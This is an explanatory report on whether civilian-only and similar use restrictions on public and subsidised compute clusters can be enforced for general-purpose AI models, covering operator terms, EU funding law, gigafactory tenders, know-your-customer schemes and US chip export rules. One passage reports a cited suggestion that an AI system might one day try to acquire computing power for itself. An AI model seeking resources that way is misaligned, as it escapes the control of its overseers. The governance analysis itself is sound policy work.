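# Can use restrictions on compute clusters be enforced for general-purpose AI models?

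## What is a use restriction on a compute cluster, and what would enforcing it take?

A compute cluster is a group of computers on a fast shared network that can work together on one task. Each computer, or node, holds several chips suited to artificial intelligence (AI) calculations, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The operator, which runs the cluster and grants access to it, may be a public laboratory, a university, a donor or a cloud company. A use restriction is a condition the operator attaches to that access, forbidding use of the cluster for certain purposes, of which military work is a common example.

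Operators measure access in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), and a user's allocation is the number of hours they are granted. On shared academic machines, researchers draw on a stock of hours or credits and submit jobs to scheduling software, which queues them. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, the wait for a job to run is often long.

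### Why developers apply for subsidised time

Most academics have few chips of their own. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited by word of mouth and social media. Renting has since become more expensive. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for hire at short notice were sold out. At the later price, 50,000 GPU-hours cost about $117,500.

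Public programmes give away compute in such amounts. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body behind a network of public supercomputers, offers small companies and startups up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months. Its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. This is a mid-sized grant, since the industrial allocations in *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4I, run from 5,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Donors provide some of the pilot's capacity, and NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had pledged one million H100 hours.

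The allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train Pythia-6.9B, an open language model of modest size, about eight times, or to train one considerably larger model. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from timed training steps that eight H100s need 32 days to train Pythia-6.9B, which is roughly 6,100 GPU-hours. The allocation would not be enough to train anything near the frontier, where developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

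### How a model is made, and what leaves the cluster

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. The developer trains the model by giving it large amounts of text to predict. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The first and most expensive stage of training, pre-training, gives the model its broad abilities. For leading models, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

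Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model that learns from a collection of radiological images. Inference is running the model to get answers. The difference in compute between these stages matters for enforcement because pre-training a competent model takes a cluster, while researchers often fine-tune smaller models on individual computers that no cluster operator monitors.

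Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A developer can keep the weights private and sell answers over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Downstream use is anything that people do with a model after it has been trained on the cluster.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers on the law) and that others can build into many different products. Such a model is almost certainly dual-use, since a model that summarises documents well will summarise both hospital records and intelligence reports. "Dual-use" has two overlapping senses. In research funding and export control, it means serving both civilian and military needs. In the safety literature,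 it more often means research that can do good but can also be misused to cause harm.

### Three kinds of condition, and one case

Conditions on access come in three kinds, though a single phrase in a contract can mix them.

- **Who the user is.** One of the European programme's calls accepts only applicants from industry, as EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* explains. Other conditions of this kind turn on nationality, ownership or a place on a sanctions list.
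- **What the user does on the cluster.** The operator permits some work and forbids other work, and the condition covers the jobs that run there during the allocation.
- **What anyone later does with the result.** The condition reaches past the end of the allocation, to the model and to whoever has it by then.

Suppose a consortium receives 50,000 GPU-hours on a public cluster for "civilian research only". It trains a general language model and publishes the weights. A defence contractor then downloads them and fine-tunes the model for military work on its own computers. It is unclear who, if anyone, broke the condition.

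If "civilian" describes the user, nobody broke the restriction, because the contractor never had an account and nothing suggests that the consortium misrepresented itself.

If the phrase describes the work on the cluster, the consortium kept its word under the test that EU research funding uses to decide whether research is civilian. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"*, written for the Horizon 2020 programme, bases that test on a project's objective rather than its participants or subject. A project that improves a dual-use technology is eligible if it is motivated only by civil applications and limited to them. Defence research institutes can take part, as British, Swedish and Norwegian ones did under the previous programme, which was equally civilian, and even work on explosives can qualify.

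But suppose an email shows that the contractor asked for exactly this model and the consortium agreed to build it before applying for the hours. The consortium has then arguably broken the condition, even though the code, data, chips and weights are the same in both cases. Only the consortium's intent differs, and the cluster has no record of it.

On the third reading, where the condition covers results, the military use clearly violates it, but it is hard to say who is responsible, because the contractor promised the operator nothing and the consortium did no military work. To hold the consortium responsible, the terms would have to make it answerable for what others do with the model, or require it to pass the condition on in a licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says it is unclear, more generally, who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model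 for harmful ends.

### What enforcement needs

Arms control has dealt with similar problems for much longer, and its vocabulary is useful. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes between monitoring, which gathers data; verification, which judges whether a party is complying; and enforcement, which attaches rewards and penalties to that judgement. A cluster operator therefore needs four things: a rule clear enough that a breach can be identified, a way to detect breaches, proof that holds up if the user disputes it, and a sanction that matters to the user.

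Defining the rule is already difficult. In its proposal *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026), CESAER, an association of universities of science and technology, accepts yes-or-no classification for legal compliance, as in export control, but rejects it for designing research programmes. CESAER argues that all advanced technology in strategic fields has some relevance to defence, so the question is "one of degree, not kind". That may well be right about technology, but an operator deciding whether to close an account still needs a yes-or-no answer.

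Enforcement also requires a sanction, which is the requirement people most easily forget. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, takes up a distinction from Iklé's follow-up article between restorative measures, which only put things back as they were, and punitive ones. A violator who faces only restorative measures has little to lose. Cancelling the unused part of an allocation is restorative in this sense, because the user forfeits hours that were free and keeps whatever the used hours produced.

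A sanction deters a user only if p × L > G, where G is what the user gains from the forbidden work, L is the user's loss if the operator punishes it, and p is the chance of punishment. If the gain is the market price of the hours, $117,500, and the operator punishes one breach in ten, the penalty has to cost the user more than about $1.2 million. To punish a breach, the operator must notice it, then prove it, then be willing to act, so p is the product of the chances of each step. On the last two steps, Roberts remarks that states that doubt American evidence of cheating may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to penalties. An operator whose job is to support its users could be tempted to do the same.

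### The four moments at which an operator can check

The operator has the most leverage at **admission**, because it has not yet granted any compute and can easily refuse an applicant who doesn't make the case for access. But it also has the least evidence at this stage, because it can only examine what the applicant promises to do. Under EuroHPC JU's entry-level scheme, *Playground Access AI Factories*, the evaluation consists of an eligibility check and a technical check and takes at most two working days. According to the European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, confirm that their work has an exclusively civil focus; reviewers check this when they assess the proposal, and officials may check again during the project. A false statement at admission is a clear breach if someone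 can later show that it was false.

While the work is **running**, the operator controls the machines and has records of which account used how many chips for how long. It can stop a job or suspend an account, which hurts a user halfway through a training run far more than one who has finished. The main difficulty is proving a violation, because the operator has to infer the purpose from a pattern of computing, and a general-purpose model has many possible uses.

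The consortium controls every copy of the model only until the **release of the weights**. An operator could require notice before publication, require a particular licence, or forbid publication. A breach is easy to spot if the weights appear on a public website, but very hard to spot if the consortium gives them privately to a single contractor. After publication, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, but they cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

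During **later use**, the model runs on machines the operator doesn't control, and the operator usually has no contract with the person using it. The operator may learn of the contractor's work from a newspaper or a procurement notice. Technical evidence might help. Researchers are developing marks for model weights and tests of whether one model descends from another, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists making such marks survive modification as an open problem. Even if the evidence were perfect, the contractor would have no account to lose. The operator's one ready sanction is to refuse the consortium's next application, which would punish a party that may have kept all its promises.

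### The four roles of a compute provider

Much of the later work on what operators could do builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It proposed that governments use compute providers, mainly large cloud companies, as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use banks against money laundering. It gave the providers four roles and assessed how feasible each was with the technology of the time.

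| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects weights, data and facilities against theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, not against expert and persistent attackers |
| Keeping records | Stores information on customers and their use of the machines | High; providers already do it for billing |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what type of job is running and how much computing it takes | Likely for all three where the use is large; impossible for details of code and data unless the provider looks at them |
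| Enforcing | Limits or cuts off access | High for an account; impossible for a particular model unless the provider looks at code or data |

Heim and colleagues stress that the last two roles are distinct. A provider may act on a police tip without verifying anything itself, and it may respond to a breach it has verified with a fine or a report to the authorities while leaving the account open. In the consortium case, good records would let the operator show a year later which account trained a given model and when, but not whether the training was civilian research.

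They also designed the scheme for a different target, frontier AI, and deliberately spared small customers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Khandelwal and colleagues put the speed of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, at 310 trillion such operations a second. At that speed, A100s would perform about 5.6 × 10^22 operations in 50,000 GPU-hours, less than a hundredth of the EU's figure. A system that monitors only customers near that threshold would not cover the consortium, even though a condition like "civilian research only" applies however much compute a customer uses.

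Later papers have mostly extended the parts of the scheme that deal with counting and identification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adopts compute accounting, which means estimating how many operations each customer has used. It proposes that cloud companies report the totals twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) draws on Heim and colleagues to catalogue 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari rates providers' billing records as usable now, but says counters built into chips still need research and development.

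## What do public and subsidised clusters forbid?

Few operators ban military work outright. Of six sets of terms from the United States and Czechia, only one does. The other operators mostly require users to stick to the project in their application, and exclude people who are under sanctions or don't belong to certain institutions. EU law used to reserve the bloc's public supercomputers for civil applications, but no longer does. EU lawmakers now expect the largest publicly backed clusters to help develop AI for defence.

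### Six sets of terms

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), the US Department of Energy's centre for open science, has the strictest terms. Its appropriate use policy, dated January 2019, forbids "any military or defense end use or application". Users also may not keep their results proprietary, because NERSC supports research "intended to be published in open scientific journals". One passage of the policy excludes software and data under US export control, but another allows them with NERSC's written approval.

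The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) belongs to the same department as NERSC, and its terms share much of NERSC's wording but contain no general ban on military work. NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy*, updated in February 2026, forbids classified data and the design or development of nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction. Neither rule would cover a model that plans supply routes for an army, if it needed no classified data. NLR could host that model if the department or the laboratory's computing centre authorised the work, whereas NERSC's terms, on any natural reading, would forbid it.

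Idaho National Laboratory (INL), another Department of Energy site, relies mainly on the account request to restrict use. Users must keep to the purpose they stated in the request and get approval before changing it. In INL's example, a user approved for density functional theory, a way of calculating how electrons behave in materials, would need new approval to simulate astrophysics. Outside users must also renew their accounts every year and summarise what they did.

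ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on machines at US research centres, has a similar rule. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) limits users to work "consistent with the stated allocation request goals" and forbids use for financial gain. *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* (Harrison) limits users of Empire AI, a New York research consortium, to "the approved project activities". The Czech centre IT4I requires users to stay within the scope of the approved project (IT4Innovations, 2022). None of the three operators mentions military work.

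The table sorts the terms by the three kinds of condition.

| Operator | Who may use the machine | What they may do on it | What they owe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | Most foreign nationals, subject to US sanctions | Authorised work, with no military or defence end use | No proprietary results |
| NLR | Most foreign nationals, but not citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan or North Korea | Authorised work, with no design of weapons of mass destruction | Whatever their grant or employer requires |
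| INL | Most foreign nationals, subject to US sanctions; logins only from the country of the user's institution or from the US | The work in the account request | Best efforts to publish; disclosure of inventions to the US government |
| ACCESS | People whom the project leader has vetted | The approved project, without financial gain | Acknowledgement; research meant for publication |
| Empire AI | Members of consortium institutions who live in the US, with exceptions by permission | The approved project | Acknowledgement and a short report |
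| IT4I | Public and commercial users, except those under sanctions | The approved project | Acknowledgement and a closing report |

Holding users to their approved project works well for traditional scientific computing. Density functional theory and astrophysics use different programs, and an administrator could probably tell them apart by their file names. The rule works much less well for a consortium that wants to train a general language model. If the approved project is to "train a general-purpose language model", nearly any training choice falls within it, including choices that would suit a military customer. Because the rule can only be as narrow as the application, an operator that wanted tighter limits would have to make applicants commit to details such as the training data, the tests they will run and who will receive the weights.

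It also isn't a rule against military work. A user who openly proposes a defence project and gets approval has complied with it fully.

### Whether the terms reach the trained model

None of the six operators restricts what other people later do with a model. NERSC's ban comes closest, because "end use" can be read to cover the purpose a model eventually serves. But the ban applies to the use of NERSC's resources, and a contractor that later downloads the weights isn't using those resources.

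Operators that do make demands about results mostly want them made public. NERSC forbids secrecy, ACCESS awards time for research intended for publication, and INL wants users to make their best efforts to publish. If the consortium trained its model at NERSC for a purely civilian purpose and then published everything, including the weights, it would keep to the spirit of the openness rule, but defence contractors could then download the model. For a general-purpose model, the openness rule therefore largely defeats the military ban in the same document.

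INL also requires users to disclose inventions that arise from their work on its machines, and the US government keeps the right to use those inventions and to have others use them. INL's terms don't limit that right to civilian agencies. The right covers patentable inventions, so it would more likely apply to a new training method than to a model's weights.

At Empire AI, stored data belong to the project and its leader, and the consortium claims no intellectual property in them. Empire AI therefore does not own the weights of models trained on its cluster, and would need a separate contractual term to dictate their licence.

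### Words without definitions

NERSC's policy does not define "military", "defense" or "end use". At least four things could make a project military: who funds it, who carries it out, what it is about, and how its results will be used. Projects are often military in some of these respects but not others. For example, a university group might use an army grant to build a translation model that it publishes for everyone. Army surgeons might also adopt a model that a hospital trained on blast injuries without military funding.

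The ordinary meaning of the ban's wording better supports a broad reading, under which any defence purpose counts. But a lawyer for the user could argue that NERSC only meant to exclude what US export rules already treat as military, because "end use" is an export-control term and the same sentence also forbids transactions that would "otherwise violate" those rules. The policy does not specify which reading applies, and it has no test like the European Commission's for research grants, which is based on a project's objective.

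The term "proprietary results" is just as unclear when the result is a model. A team could publish a paper with its method and scores but keep the weights private. Whether it has then produced a proprietary result depends on whether the weights count as part of the result or as a tool built along the way. In most sciences the paper is the result, and NERSC's emphasis on journals suggests that it had papers in mind, but for a language model the weights are the valuable part.

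ACCESS does not define "financial gain" either. Suppose a researcher trains a model on an ACCESS machine, publishes it and founds a company around it two years later. The researcher has gained financially, but the rule may not have been written to stop that use of the machine.

Vague wording does not always hinder the operator. NERSC may withhold or end access "for any reason at the sole discretion of NERSC", so it can turn away a doubtful applicant without showing that the project is military. Vagueness is mainly a problem for cautious users, who cannot tell what is allowed and may avoid acceptable work, and for operators that must justify their decisions to others.

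### How Europe dropped its civil-only rule

The rules for the EU's clusters have changed more than those for any of the American ones. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018) created the EuroHPC JU, and Article 12 required that use of the EuroHPC JU's supercomputers have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The regulation defined 19 terms, including "petascale", but not "civil applications".

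The civil-only condition probably came with the EU's funding. Up to €386 million of the EU's €486 million contribution was from Horizon 2020, the research programme whose grants carried the same condition.

In 2021 a new regulation replaced the first one. It dropped the word "exclusive", and its Article 16 required only that use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications", which leaves room for exceptions. It also created an explicit exception by requiring EuroHPC JU's executive director to grant direct access, at the EU's request, in cases that the EU considered "essential for its security and defence". The funding had also changed by then. Horizon Europe, the successor programme, supplied up to €900 million of about €3.1 billion, and that share paid for research projects. The money for buying and running machines came from the Digital Europe Programme.

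Neither version is likely to have bound individual users. Both sentences describe how the supercomputers as a group are to be used, and both regulations left the conditions of access to EuroHPC JU's governing board. If 95 of every 100 projects are civilian, the supercomputers as a group do "focus on civilian applications", even though the other five projects are not civilian. The sentence would have bound a user only if the board had made it a condition of access.

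EU bodies were advertising the machines to the defence sector before the civilian wording disappeared. AI Factories are EuroHPC supercomputers equipped for AI work, with support staff and services. The press release that opened the call to host them, *EU boosts European AI developers with the AI Factories call for proposals*, named "defence and aerospace" among the sectors they would serve. Slides that EuroHPC JU had produced by July 2025 also listed defence, alongside climate and mobility. An applicant who read these documents would have had little reason to think defence was forbidden, though neither document grants access and a defence company can do civilian work.

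#### The regulations of December 2025 and January 2026

The main change in EU funding law was the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), which amended five earlier regulations to steer EU money towards defence. It gave the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for EuroHPC's machines, the aim of supporting dual-use projects and the task of deploying AI Factories and the much larger AI Gigafactories. In the preamble, the lawmakers wrote that gigafactories should become key infrastructure for "a rapid expansion of the power of AI in defence technologies".

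Horizon Europe still has a civil-only rule, with an exception for the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, which funds start-ups and small companies that are too risky for private investors. Most Accelerator support may now go to innovations with potential dual-use applications, as long as they also advance civilian use. The Accelerator's scheme for companies that are ready to grow may fund critical defence technologies directly. EUbusiness reported that in June 2026 the EU launched a €100 million call for defence companies to scale up and extended research funding to defence.

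The regulation, which was written to fund defence work, defines defence technologies as those embodied in defence products or needed to develop and manufacture them. An existing EU directive lists the products. The EuroHPC regulation, which was meant to exclude defence work, has no such definition. This definition still does not settle the consortium's case, because an arms manufacturer may find a general language model useful without needing it to develop or manufacture its products.

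The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which governs EuroHPC JU today, followed a month later. Its version of the article on who may use the supercomputers, and for what, does not mention civil or civilian applications. The machines are open to public and private users, primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by smaller companies. Elsewhere, the regulation adds "security-use needs" to the scientific, societal, environmental and industrial needs that EuroHPC technology should serve. None of its nine new definitions explains "security-use", which could mean police work, the protection of computer networks, border control or the armed forces.

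#### What binds a user now

A civil-only condition no longer follows from the regulation, so it would have to come from the terms of a particular call or from the project's other funding. EuroHPC JU's FAQ for the AI Factories lists three general duties: users acknowledge the resources in publications, contribute to events that share the results, and submit a final report. The FAQ has no civil-only condition, but one could still appear in the access policy, terms of reference and further documents for each call, to which it refers applicants. The page for EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) announces "a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence" but does not define "ethical". Experts assess proposals to that call for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

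The project's funding can still impose a civil-only condition. A consortium with an ordinary Horizon Europe grant must keep the project exclusively civil in focus, wherever the computing takes place. That rule does not apply to a start-up that has no grant and receives free hours for its own innovation. Two users could therefore train the same model on the same machine with only one of them bound by the civil-only condition. The operator would need to know how each project is funded to know which rule to enforce.

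The EU has relaxed its conditions on what its support may be used for, but tightened those on who may receive it. Its concern has shifted from European laboratories doing military work to the wrong countries benefiting from that work. Under the 2025 regulation, only companies established in the EU, Ukraine or certain closely associated countries may receive Accelerator money for critical defence technologies, and companies under foreign control need government-approved guarantees. In a note on its changes to the 2026 regulation, the Council of the European Union described stronger safeguards on outsiders in gigafactory consortia as a way of "fending off threats" to the EU's strategic interests.

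### The gigafactory tender

The EU defines an AI gigafactory as a site that can handle the whole life of a very large model, from development to running it for users on a large scale. It must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI Factories. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) came out on 30 July. Bidding for one of its two lots closed on 3 December 2026, and the other stays open until 4 February 2027.

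Public money covers a minority of each site's cost. The EU may contribute the equivalent of up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that. Each contributor gets access time in proportion to its contribution. If the states match the EU exactly, public bodies will control roughly a third of the capacity at most, and the private consortium will sell the rest.

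The EU's share of the capacity and the national shares are subject to different rules. EuroHPC JU's governing board sets the conditions for the EU's share, including "specific rules" for projects "related to security". The 2026 regulation does not require those projects to be civilian. Each government decides how its national share is used. EuroHPC JU explains in its gigafactory FAQ that member states will "manage, allocate and use" the capacity they receive. Nothing in that answer prevents a government from giving all of its hours to its defence ministry.

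The commercial share is the hardest to oversee. Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, criticises the tender in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Its main concern is anchor customers, the large buyers whose early commitments make a site commercially viable. The tender allows global cloud companies to be anchor customers. They may keep operational autonomy over the capacity they buy and the services they sell from it, and the sovereignty rules that govern the rest of the site may not apply to those services.

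The gigafactory's operator sells capacity to a cloud company, which resells it to users the operator has never dealt with. The operator may know how many chips the cloud company occupies. But unless their contract passes use restrictions on to those users, the operator has no agreement with the person who trains the model and no reason to know what the model is for.

Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* is more reassuring. It reports that foreign technology companies may join consortia or buy capacity only if they meet conditions on EU control, security and jurisdiction. The two accounts are compatible if the conditions apply to the cloud company itself and the exemption applies to what it sells to others. Under the regulation, access agreements with foreign entities that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security also need approval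 from a body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. That body would be well placed to insist on conditions for the cloud company's own customers, though the regulation does not require it to.

Germany's AI industry association wanted stricter limits. In a letter before the tender, KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium dominated or controlled by non-European cloud giants and to give European users priority. Both requests concern who benefits from the machines, so they would still allow a Munich AI company to train models for drones.

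Two statements about the gigafactories concern the models themselves. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform announced the tender, with its original deadline, in *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, which promises that AI developed at the gigafactories "will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics". These standards cover how a model is built and behaves, and a military model could meet them.

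The other is in the 2026 regulation, under which the EU may give projects that develop open frontier models free time on AI Factories and gigafactories. The resulting models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe, and these groups include defence ministries and arms manufacturers. As at NERSC, the only firm obligation about what happens to the model is to share it.

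### Reasons for keeping restrictions, and for dropping them

Funders' mandates explain most of the restrictions that exist. The Department of Energy's nuclear energy office is a primary sponsor of INL's machines, so INL gives priority to nuclear energy research. Funding rules can also limit commercial use. IT4I commits to following the EU's state aid rules, under which free computing must not become an unlawful subsidy to a company. This may also be why the EuroHPC regulations of 2018 and 2021 required commercial users to pay market prices and capped their share of the EU's computing time at 20%. These restrictions help funders account for their money, and a funder is usually satisfied if the application and final report appear to comply.

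Export law gives operators a more practical reason for restrictions. NERSC generally admits foreign nationals, protects files mainly with passwords and permissions, and provides no explicit encryption on its networks. It says it does this to facilitate open science. The government controls the export of weapons data, so a machine run this way is a poor place for it, and keeping it off spares other users the security measures it would require. This argument supports bans on particular kinds of data much better than it supports a ban on military purposes, because a general-purpose model can have a military purpose without any controlled data in its training set.

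Public consent is another reason for civilian-only rules, since people may support public science, and researchers may join a project, on the understanding that the work is civilian. EU lawmakers treated Horizon Europe's civil-only rule as roughly this kind of commitment even as they weakened it. They called the change a "targeted exception", limited it to the current budget period and required the Commission to monitor its use.

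They justified the exception by citing the war in Ukraine and "unprecedented geopolitical instability". They argued that defence companies struggle to raise private money because investors see too much risk, and that small companies in the sector have a harder time than small companies elsewhere. In their view, the EU's existing defence fund lacked the "scale, flexibility or speed" needed. They also expected civilian and military research to benefit each other, which a strict separation would prevent.

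One of their arguments was that the old arrangement "might create uncertainties" for defence companies about whether a dual-use technology could receive support. CESAER's view that relevance to defence is a matter of degree creates the same problem. If companies that know their own plans cannot tell whether their technology is eligible, an operator enforcing the rule will be even less able to tell, because it sees only an application and some running jobs.

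That is a good argument against an undefined ban, but it doesn't show that every ban is useless. NLR's list of forbidden weapons is short and leaves far less to argue about, and the Commission's test for civil research at least has a stated criterion. Even a vague rule gives an operator grounds to refuse applicants who are candid about what they want. If a start-up asked for EuroHPC hours to train a model that picks artillery targets, the 2018 regulation would have given reviewers a clear reason to refuse. The 2026 regulation does not, so reviewers would have to find a reason in the terms of the call.

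## Can the operator know who is behind an account?

Conditions on who may use a cluster seem the easiest kind to enforce, because passports record nationality and company registers name directors. An operator can often confirm within a day that a researcher works at the university named in the application. Checking a company takes longer, because it may belong to a second company, which may belong to a third in a country whose company register isn't public. Banks have dealt with this problem for decades, and most proposals for cloud computing copy their know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

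### How the check works

Practice varies by country, but a bank that takes on a business customer usually goes through these steps.

1. The customer gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the bank compares them with official documents. The bank also identifies the person who opens the account and confirms that this person may act for the company.
2. The bank asks which human beings ultimately own or control the company. These are its beneficial owners. The usual line in US banking is 25% of the shares, plus one person who runs the business.
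3. The bank compares the names of the company, its owners and its directors with sanctions lists. For exports, the main American list is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive certain goods without a licence.
4. The bank rates the risk. A customer with opaque owners or business in a high-risk country has to explain where its money comes from and document each layer of ownership.
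5. The bank repeats the screening as lists and owners change. It also watches for activity that doesn't fit what the customer told it, and reports its suspicions to the authorities.

The second step is the weakest. Suppose an investor owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a start-up that applies for GPU-hours. Multiplying the shares gives the investor 24% of the start-up, just under the threshold, although the investor controls the holding company and the holding company may be the start-up's largest shareholder. Control can also come from a loan, a veto on the board or a family tie, and the checker mostly learns of these from the customer. Screening against a list of names has the same weakness, because it misses a subsidiary with a new name unless somebody has already traced it to its parent.

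A bank can also learn more from the fifth step than a cluster operator can, because it sees who pays its customer and whom the customer pays. The operator sees chip activity, which reveals something about the job but very little about the customer's partners.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applied the idea to AI. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers before renting them advanced chips. The United States had restricted exports of those chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use them over the internet.

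Under their scheme, the US government would set a threshold, counted in total operations, above which the checks would apply. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations, so they would need no new measuring equipment. For customers above the threshold, they would gather information, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The government could also order them to refuse particular customers. The Commerce Department would build up the staff to design and run the scheme with industry, and the United States would press other countries to adopt similar rules.

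The scheme is modelled on banking, where the company that deals with the customer does the checking and the state sets the criteria and the penalties. A developer could evade it by splitting its work between two clouds, just as a bank customer can avoid a report on a large cash deposit by making several small ones. Egan and Heim therefore asked providers to cooperate, and asked the government to explain what competitors may tell each other without breaking antitrust law.

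They preferred checks to a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that under a ban, American cloud companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or found other suppliers. They also saw rented chips as easier to control than exported ones, because a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, while an exporter cannot take a chip back. In a footnote, they added that an AI system might one day try to acquire computing power for itself, and that requiring each customer to be a legitimate legal entity would make this harder.

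The scheme, like Heim and colleagues' later proposal, exempts users as small as the consortium. An operator that wants to enforce "civilian research only" has to run the checks on small users too, without the customer revenue that pays for compliance departments at large cloud companies.

### American rules up to 2025

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, find out whether the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign, and verify the identity of those who were. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to report to the department any foreign customer's order that could lead to a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber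 activity, and the reporting requirement on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the basis for the reports on training, but the department could still have pursued the identity checks under the 2021 order, which remained in force. Its 2026 rules instead apply to the export of the chips that data centres run on.

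California's legislature came closer to putting such duties into a statute. Its bill SB 1047, passed in August 2024, defined a computing cluster as networked machines that can perform at least 10^20 operations a second and can train AI. At the A100's speed of 310 trillion operations a second, that takes about 320,000 A100s, far more than a public research cluster has. The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a model of more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. The operator then had to:

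- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- log the internet addresses behind each access, and keep its records for seven years;
- be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

SB 1047 was unusual in requiring cluster operators to collect a customer's business purpose as well as a name. Operators would have had to validate this information again whenever a customer returned for another large run, but the bill gave no method for validating a purpose. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how risky their use was. SB 53, the AI safety law California adopted a year later, puts no such duties on cluster operators.

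In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, warned companies that they may need a licence if they know their chips or services will help train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, on behalf of a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities may infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so a cloud company can't protect itself by not asking. If a customer answers with a plausible lie, the company is probably safe from prosecution, but the customer still trains the model.

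### The rules of 2026

#### Chips for China

The first of the two 2026 rules, printed in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, made exports to China easier and attached KYC conditions to them. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but under the rule it reviews applications case by case if exporters supply certain assurances. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, puts licence approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 at nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

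The exporter had to confirm that the chips were not for a military or weapons end use and that no military end user would get remote access to them. It had to send BIS a description of the recipient's KYC procedures. It also had to list the intended remote users who were in, or had a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

If the recipient rented out the chips, the exporter also had to verify a commitment that the recipient and its customers would not transfer weights trained on the chips to end users not disclosed in the licence, or without authorisation from BIS. They also would not give military users remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the restriction on transfers rules out publishing the weights, since anybody could download them. None of the six American and Czech clusters described earlier has a comparable term.

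The rule is much stricter about hardware than about customers. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test chips from every shipment, but no independent body has to test the KYC procedures. BIS promises to confirm the exporter's statements routinely, using whatever methods it finds appropriate, but for the KYC procedures it starts from the recipient's own account of its diligence.

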